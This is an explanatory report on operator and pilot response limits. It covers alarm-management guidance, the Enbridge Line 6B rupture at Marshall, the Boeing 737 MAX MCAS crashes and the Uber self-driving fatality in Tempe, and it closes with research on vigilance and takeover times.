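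For each proposed alarm, engineers write down the likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long she has to do it. They then choose a trigger reading that leaves time for the action to work but doesn't set off the alarm during normal operation. The priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how soon they would follow. According to ABB, which sells control systems, EEMUA recommends making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. If most alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide which to deal with first.

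EEMUA's target is less than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. Emerson, a supplier, reports that published guidance treats a long-term average of 12 alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. In IChemE's example, a flood starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes, so a brief lull does not end it.

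In 2011 many plants were far from these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with typical industry figures. A standing alarm is one that stays active.

| | Alarms a day (average) | Standing alarms (average) | Peak in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
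| Power | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
| Other industries | 900 | 35 | 180 |

At the petrochemical peak of 180, the operator gets a new alarm about every 3 seconds. The alarm flood at Milford Haven was on this scale, which is many times the recommended limit but not unusual for the industry. Even at the limit, the operator has only a minute for each alarm. The supervisor of the invented tank needed 3 minutes to diagnose one stuck valve, so the limit makes sense only if most alarms in an upset need little thought.

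A good daily average is also weak evidence, because a plant could meet the target of 144 alarms a day even if all of them arrived within the same half-hour. The guidance therefore sets a separate limit for upsets. According to Emerson, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the drafting committees. The nuclear time rules also began as expert judgement.

### Counting the operator as a safeguard

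Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often a fault will get past every safeguard and cause an accident. The analyst starts with how often the fault occurs and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails:

**accidents per year = faults per year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × ...**

Suppose a reaction vessel's cooling fails once every 10 years. A high-temperature alarm tells the operator to close the feed valve, but she fails to close it 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown should then stop the feed, but it fails 1 time in 100. The estimated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident every 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one every 1,000 years.

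The operator's response is a credited human action, which the analyst may include only if the alarm is independent of the fault, the operator has a written instruction and training in it, and she has enough time by the test in the first section. If a broken temperature sensor caused the problem, for example, the alarm cannot depend on that sensor. The analyst usually gives no further credit for a second alarm to the same person, because whatever made her miss the first is likely to make her miss the second.

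A typical and cautious assumption is that the operator fails 1 time in 10. SPAR-H, the nuclear method, gave a failure rate of about 1 in 90 for a crew with normal time and 1 in 10 for a crew with barely enough. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum post that describes British practice, treats 1 in 10 as a limit. If a company claims a lower rate, the alarm system and its operator together count as a safety-related system and must meet a formal reliability standard.

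Even an assumed operator failure rate of 1 in 10 is too optimistic during an alarm flood. A white paper published by Digital Refining points out that some plants assume unrealistic failure rates for their operators, especially where alarms already exceed the manageable maximum. If the operator of the reaction vessel misses half her alarms during an upset, instead of 1 in 10, accidents become five times as frequent as the analysis predicts. The cooling failure may itself set off dozens of other alarms, so the analyst needs to know how she performs during an upset and can learn very little about that from her record on a quiet night.

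### The rupture at Marshall

The Canadian company Enbridge ran Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton. The pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time on 25 July 2010, while an operator was shutting it down for a planned 10 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the next 17 hours in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

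Three alarms reached the operator almost at once, including one for low pressure at the Marshall pump station. Within 5 minutes, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it raised its most severe leak alarm. The analyst who interpreted the software's output blamed column separation, a vapour bubble that forms where pressure is too low and breaks the column of liquid. The leak alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped moving. The operator and his mentor, each with about 30 years' experience, took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

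The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarms returned, and the pressure at Marshall stayed close to zero. The operator told a colleague that the line either had drained during the shutdown or was leaking. After almost an hour, he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. A shift lead had him stop at 5:03.

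An on-call supervisor then joined a phone call in which a second analyst said the alarms were false. The supervisor could treat them as a leak or as column separation, and advised the staff to try again. They pumped from 7:20 to 7:52 with the same result. The operator on the next shift reviewed the data and found the sudden pressure drop from the evening before. When a shift lead asked whether to send someone to walk the line, a regional manager thought it unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a leak. The manager agreed to a third start.

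Residents had been calling emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a natural gas leak and found none. At 11:17 a.m. a gas utility worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and the control room began closing valves a minute later.

The two restarts lasted about an hour and a half in total and pumped out about 683,000 gallons, 81% of the oil spilled. The staff therefore had 10 hours after the first alarms to prevent most of the spill, and the necessary action took about a minute. As at Three Mile Island, they had plenty of time but misdiagnosed the problem. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by October 2011 Enbridge put the cost of the response and clean-up at $767 million.

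### Why the 10-minute rule failed

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation, which required operators to shut down a line if they could not establish the reason for an abnormal reading within 10 minutes. The company adopted it after its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991. In that accident, control room staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour.

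A wrong explanation also satisfies that wording. A separate procedure covered this gap by requiring a shutdown if staff could not clear a suspected column separation within 10 minutes. But during the first restart, a shift lead used an unapproved draft that allowed time to refill the line before the 10 minutes began. He estimated that refilling would take 20 minutes, which would have allowed half an hour from the start of pumping, but the line ran for almost twice as long. One operator told NTSB investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit.

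Their experience made column separation a plausible explanation. An analyst said that three out of five calls about leak alarms in a typical 12-hour shift turned out to be column separation. Analysts received an average of only 1.6 to 4.2 such calls per shift in 2010, so a limit on alarm rates would not have helped. A large leak also leaves a void in the pipe, which the software could misclassify as a vapour bubble. But Enbridge had recorded only three leak alarms from column separation on Line 6B since July 2009, none of them near Marshall, where the land is nearly flat. The operators did not check the elevation or the alarm history before accepting the analyst's view.

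It was also unclear who was making the diagnosis. Operators had the authority to stop the line without fear of punishment. Analysts were instructed to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision to the operator. But the control room's procedures led operators to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false" from the analyst. The supervisor, who outranked everyone in the discussion, also deferred to the analyst. Several people assumed that someone else had ruled out a leak, much as two senior operators at the Hope Creek nuclear plant had each assumed that the other was in charge of the control room.

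The rule may even have made the company less careful, because managers trusted it to keep any leak small. Enbridge's spill plan assumed that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within 8 minutes, but the control room took more than 17 hours. The plan depended on the operators, yet the simulators they used to practise for leaks did not reproduce the leak software's alarms.

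An automatic shutdown after 10 minutes would have prevented the argument about what the readings meant. It would also stop the line for harmless vapour bubbles, and closing valves suddenly can send damaging pressure surges along a pipe. A less drastic remedy is to keep the line stopped until someone has evidence that it is intact. The night shift kept pumping while they waited for proof of a leak, and the NTSB criticised Enbridge's procedures for not ensuring that staff ruled one out first.

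### The US rules for pipeline control rooms

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) adopted rules for control rooms in 2009, after Congress ordered it to address fatigue and other human factors. Section 192.631 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers gas pipelines, and section 195.446 covers those carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. Companies had until August 2011 to write their procedures, so Enbridge did not yet have to comply when Line 6B burst.

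To limit fatigue, a company must give controllers enough time off between shifts for eight hours of continuous sleep and set its own maximum working hours. Enbridge's 2011 plan allowed up to seven 12-hour shifts in a row for emergency cover, or 84 hours in a week. The federal maximum for a nuclear operator is 72.

The rules also require a written plan for managing alarms but set no maximum alarm rate. Each month the company must look for sensors that staff have taken out of service, alarms they have switched off and false alarms. At least once a year it must check the alarm settings and the controllers' workload. These checks address a weakness at Marshall, where the leak software had the wrong pressures for a pump station that was closed off for an inspection. This gave staff another reason to distrust the software's alarms, and the analyst corrected the pressures only around the end of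 the first restart.

Pipeline companies train and qualify their own controllers, who do not hold a federal licence as reactor operators do. At Enbridge the process took about six months and ended with written and oral examinations and 10 shifts without help from a mentor. Controllers had to requalify every three years. Shift leads, analysts and supervisors did not, although they took part in the key decisions at Marshall. NTSB recommended that PHMSA extend the qualification rules to them and require control room staff to train as a team. In 2017 PHMSA amended its control-room rules to include team exercises for controllers and the colleagues they would work with in an emergency.

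Such rules depend on people following them under pressure. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* quoted the NTSB's chair as saying that Enbridge's staff failed to follow their own shutdown procedures "through three shifts". It also reported that PHMSA had proposed a $3.7 million fine, a record at the time. Canada's National Energy Board later checked the Edmonton control room and also noted that staff had not followed approved procedures.

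### Testing whether a shift has enough people

British plants can test their staffing with a method that the consultancy Entec developed for HSE in 2001. Under this method, which sets no minimum crew size, assessors choose the most demanding situations a plant could face, such as a major leak at night, and work through each with the people who would have to deal with it. They ask whether the shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant back to a safe state in time.

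To detect a problem, someone must be watching the process continuously, without telephone calls or paperwork that might make her miss an alarm. To diagnose it, she needs reliable information and quick access to anyone whose help she depends on. To recover, the plant needs enough people to do the work, working radios, and somebody else free to call the emergency services. If any of these conditions is not met, the staffing arrangement fails for that situation, even if the shift copes easily with everything else.

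The assessors then rate the organisation on factors such as training, fatigue, teamwork and how clearly it defines roles. This second part covers weaknesses that a headcount would not reveal. Six people were available during the night at Marshall: two operators, two shift leads, an analyst and an on-call supervisor. A seventh would have helped only if she had been willing to question the analyst's explanation and someone had been willing to listen to her.

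## Airline cockpits and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The crews at Three Mile Island and Marshall had hours to correct a wrong diagnosis, but airline pilots may have only minutes, and they have to keep the aircraft flying while they think. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Both were new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and on each, a faulty reading from one sensor had set off an automatic function that pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise such a fault and deal with it within about four seconds.

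### What MCAS did

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that these engines pushed the nose up when the angle was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessor.

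MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed down again five seconds later. A sensor stuck at a high reading would therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

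Boeing at first restricted MCAS to high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. On the accident flights, a full movement took 9 or 10 seconds. If a pilot reacted in 4 seconds, MCAS would already have moved the stabiliser by about 1 degree, more than the original limit.

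MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The sensors are mounted on the outside of the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, cites at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, pushed the nose down only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column.

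### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a left-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran continuously. MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. A pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

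A different crew took the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning.

| Time from lift-off | Events on Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|
| a few seconds before | Captain's stick shaker starts |
| 0:04 | First officer reports that the speed displays disagree |
| 0:32 | First officer reports that the altitude displays disagree |
| 1:12 | First officer tells air traffic control of a "flight control problem" |
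| 1:53 | Flaps reach the retracted position; automatic trim pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds |
| 2:27 | The crew has extended the flaps again, which keeps MCAS off |
| 4:47 | Flaps fully retracted again; MCAS resumes |
| 10:14 | First officer takes control |
| 11:14 | Recording ends |

After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept trimming it back up and mostly held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer struggled to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud between calls from an air traffic controller who kept giving the crew new headings. Neither pilot identified a stabiliser fault or used the cutout switches.

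The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed the nose up for only 1 to 4 seconds at a time. This was too little to counteract MCAS, and the pull needed to hold the nose up grew to about 100 pounds. The captain's trimming had given the crew more than five minutes to work out what was wrong, but after the handover they had only about one minute.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. Once the flaps were up and the captain was flying by hand, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds.

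The captain began trimming the nose up 3 seconds after MCAS's first nose-down movement ended, but only partly reversed it. MCAS trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds after he stopped, at least 17 seconds after its first movement began. He fully reversed the second movement, but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the recorder data, used them.

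The switches stopped MCAS but also cut off the pilots' electric trim. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which the NTSB considered consistent with the crew having switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft dived, about six minutes after takeoff.

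### The four-second assumption

An aircraft maker may rely on pilots to take an action, much as a nuclear safety case relies on operators. For MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, trim away the heavy control forces at once, and follow the emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

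The fault Boeing had in mind was a runaway stabiliser, in which the trim motor keeps running towards its limit. Pilots train for this. According to the House committee, FAA guidance presumed that they would recognise the fault and complete the procedure within four seconds. An international panel that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

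The assumption also affected the design. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed the pilot would react promptly and contain it. That rating was too low to require a second sensor, so the design in effect relied on the pilot's reaction instead. A higher rating would have forced Boeing to change the design, because FAA guidance did not accept that the failure of a single component should lead to a catastrophe.

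In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The following June, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and a question from another engineer led colleagues to discuss whether this was a safety issue. One thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting decided that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

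### Boeing's 10-second result

Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure almost six years before the first crash. In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer described simulator sessions in which test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a steep, tightening turn. One pilot recognised it and reacted in about 4 seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic because, according to later Boeing documents, the crew could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its safe speed.

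The engineer asked whether Boeing should keep the lower hazard rating and rely on training to make pilots react quickly enough, or raise the rating because some pilots would still be too slow. Boeing kept the lower rating, but repeated the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It could find no record of having shared those documents with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know about the 10-second result, that MCAS relied on a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

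The pilot's slow response in the test was reason enough to doubt the assumption. The pilot was a professional in a session held to assess this fault, while an airline crew would meet it without warning. However, one slow response in an extreme manoeuvre doesn't establish a 10-second limit for every flight, and the test came before Boeing strengthened MCAS.

### Why pilots responded differently

Boeing tested the stronger MCAS in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop, all of which suggest a runaway stabiliser. They did not get the stick shaker or disagreeing displays that the sensor failure would also have produced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

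In the real aircraft, those alerts began before MCAS activated and suggested other problems. The Lion Air crew was already dealing with unreliable airspeed readings when the trim fault appeared. The stick shaker was particularly misleading because pilots respond to a stall by lowering the nose, and MCAS was already forcing it down. The crews faced only a handful of alerts, compared with the hundreds that chemical plant operators may face in an alarm flood, but the alerts were confusing because they all came from one hidden cause that none of them indicated.

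The NTSB drew a comparison with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed probes had become blocked, and French investigators found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the problem or choose a procedure.

Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement. But each time the Lion Air captain trimmed up, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later, so his correct reaction made the fault look intermittent.

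The crews' manuals also had no description of MCAS to explain this pattern. Boeing had described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in 2014, but removed references to it from material for airlines at about the time it made the system stronger. On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading, with instructions to set the cutout switches and leave them set. The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its draft. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the House investigation suggests that the FAA grew concerned about pilot response within weeks of the first crash but did not act on this concern.

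### The reply that a procedure existed

Boeing told the House committee that its experts had seen no need to redesign MCAS for a faulty sensor because crews could manage the condition with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". This argument has some merit, since the cutout switches did stop MCAS, and a Lion Air crew that knew nothing about it saved the aircraft the night before it crashed.

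That flight is weaker support than it seems, because the crew had a third pilot to watch the aircraft while they dealt with the alerts, and they used the switches only after several activations. The NTSB grouped it with the two accident flights as a case in which the crew's response did not match Boeing's assumptions. A crew can land safely after finding the right procedure that late, but this does not show that pilots find it in four seconds.

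The Indonesian findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, list the pilots' weak manual handling, checklist use and communication among the contributing factors, along with the missing entries in the log. The House committee instead criticised Boeing and the FAA for being quick to blame the Lion Air crew. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in 2019 that the agency's recommendations concerned the gap between assumed and actual pilot responses and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

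When Ethiopia completed its own investigation in December 2022, the NTSB disputed the finding that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, and that they had managed the electric trim and engine thrust inadequately. The NTSB thus agreed with Boeing that recovery was possible, but this shows at most that recovery was feasible in the NRC's sense, not that it was reliable, so it doesn't justify the design assumption.

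### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

In 2019 Boeing announced that MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would push only once in response to a faulty reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the column. These protections, which are essentially the ones the tanker already had, make the speed of the pilot's response much less important. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train on MCAS in a simulator first. As late as January 2019, Boeing had proposed that pilots would only need to read about it.

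The FAA's method for judging pilot response applied to every airliner, so the problem extended beyond the MAX. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to notify foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and rules requiring their use. Finally, it recommended standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which action comes first, followed by a requirement to install them.

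In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act and directed the FAA to require manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner. Manufacturers must also disclose functions that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act does not specify a response time in numbers. The FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, but that rule deals mainly with faults that stay hidden until a second failure exposes them, and it sets no response time either.

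The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that helps crews to prioritise. Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that MAX aircraft receive another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Lengthening the assumed four-second response time would have been simpler, but it would not have addressed the combination of alerts, which delayed these crews more than slow physical reactions did.

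### How pilots qualify and stay current

An airline pilot in the United States normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to get the required licence, and a type rating for each kind of large aircraft or jet she flies. To earn the rating, she learns the aircraft's systems and passes a practical test, usually in a simulator. Unlike a reactor operator's licence, which covers a single plant, a 737 type rating covers the whole 737 family. Pilots who already flew an older 737 could therefore move to the MAX after a short course on the differences, without simulator training.

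Boeing made this a design goal because it saved airlines money. The House committee found that Boeing left out some safety technology, including a backup calculation of airspeed, partly because it might have led to more training. A type rating certifies that a pilot knows the aircraft as the manufacturer describes it, so more testing would not have revealed that the Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS.

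Captains at US airlines must pass a proficiency check at least once a year and complete another check or simulator session roughly every six months. The intervals for first officers are twice as long. Many airlines follow an FAA-approved alternative with its own schedule. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in situations outside normal flight. It covers full stalls, recovery from extreme pitch or bank angles (upsets), and flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading. Congress ordered the stall and upset training after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people.

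The Lion Air first officer's instructors had recorded, in some cases years before the accident, that he had trouble controlling the aircraft manually and finding the right checklist. The airline gave him extra briefings and practice, and he passed later checks, but both weaknesses reappeared on his last flight.

Routine checks can also become too predictable. In 2013, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two colleagues reported on 18 airline pilots who faced three standard emergencies in a simulator: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot can therefore pass every check on a procedure with little practice in recognising when to use it.

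### Which skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need when it fails. Casner and three colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation available, graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

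Most pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

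Casner's study was small and tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it cannot show how much anyone's skills had declined or prove that automation was the cause. Still, it suggests that more hand-flying would address the smaller part of the problem. The two MAX crews had to recognise a failed instrument behind confusing alerts, a task similar to those Casner's pilots did poorly on. Motorists who take over from an automated car may face a similar problem without a pilot's training.

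### Two pilots or one

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, and European rules require the same for airline jets. One pilot flies while the other monitors, handles the radio and reads checklists, and takes over if the first falls ill.

Manufacturers including Airbus and Dassault have explored letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that each can take breaks, and some of these flights could instead operate with two. Supporters argue that the cruise is the quietest part of a flight, that proper rest would leave both pilots fresher for landing, and that better automation could keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot returned. Pilots' unions oppose the idea and regard its main purpose as saving airlines money on crew.

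The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the plan from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The group concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, having no colleague to catch mistakes, and needing to use the toilet. A resting pilot also needs time to wake up, reach the cockpit and understand the situation before being able to help.

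The MAX accidents do not settle this debate, because both happened soon after take-off, when the plan would keep two pilots at the controls. On Lion Air 610, the second pilot was fully occupied with the checklist and the radio. The crew that survived the night before had a third pilot, who had no duties and was free to notice that the aircraft was diving.

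## Cars that drive themselves until the driver must take over

A driver who takes over from an automated car usually has an ordinary driving licence and no simulator practice of the kind airline pilots get. The driver may also have only a few seconds to take over.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to sit in the driver's seat, although remote staff may assist the car. Developers who test such cars on public roads often put an employee behind the wheel in case the software fails.

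### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

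| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle", not in the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
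| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", now in the SUV's path; holds back emergency braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road.

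The car did not brake because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms. When a situation called for hard braking, the software waited 1 second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her during that second. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to build up, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the software could not prevent a collision within those limits, it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

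The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations.

Uber had relied on the operator to find the hazard unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. The lower figure assumes that the driver would not have looked across the road until the SUV came out of a curve. The alert sounded long after that, too late to help even an attentive driver.

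### Who was held responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. The agency said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators also contributed, as did the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

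The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator can be blamed because Uber banned phone use and she probably could have stopped the car, but Uber also had good reason to doubt that its operators would always be watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, even though managers rarely checked the camera recordings. About five months before the crash, it also removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars at once. Uber relied on operators to stay attentive for safety even though its own records showed that they did not do so reliably, much as Boeing relied on pilots to respond within four seconds.

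### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched radar screens for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, though they were well trained and had an obvious reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and respond whenever it made a double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored their accuracy.

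Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. This limit helps against tiredness, but Mackworth's observers began to miss signals much sooner than that.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the laboratory decline. The National Academies describe many experiments in which observers became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, while their ability to see one stayed the same. That ability declined mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

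It is also unclear how well watching a clock face represents a real job. Some experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed signals throughout. An experiment with three displays found a decline from the first signal. In an FAA study of a task resembling air traffic control, 52 people watched 16 targets on a screen for two hours and took longer to notice changes as the session went on. These results support a general warning about long periods of watching, but they don't justify applying Mackworth's 10% to motorway driving.

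His experiment also does not fully explain the Tempe crash, because his observers were still trying to watch the clock. The NTSB attributed the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Ordinary drivers show a similar change. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and colleagues followed 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance on real roads for four weeks. By the end, drivers whose system also kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the drivers had time to get used to the system. They grew less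 attentive because they had experienced the system working, so a rest break would not restore their attention.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the car's request, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or test condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

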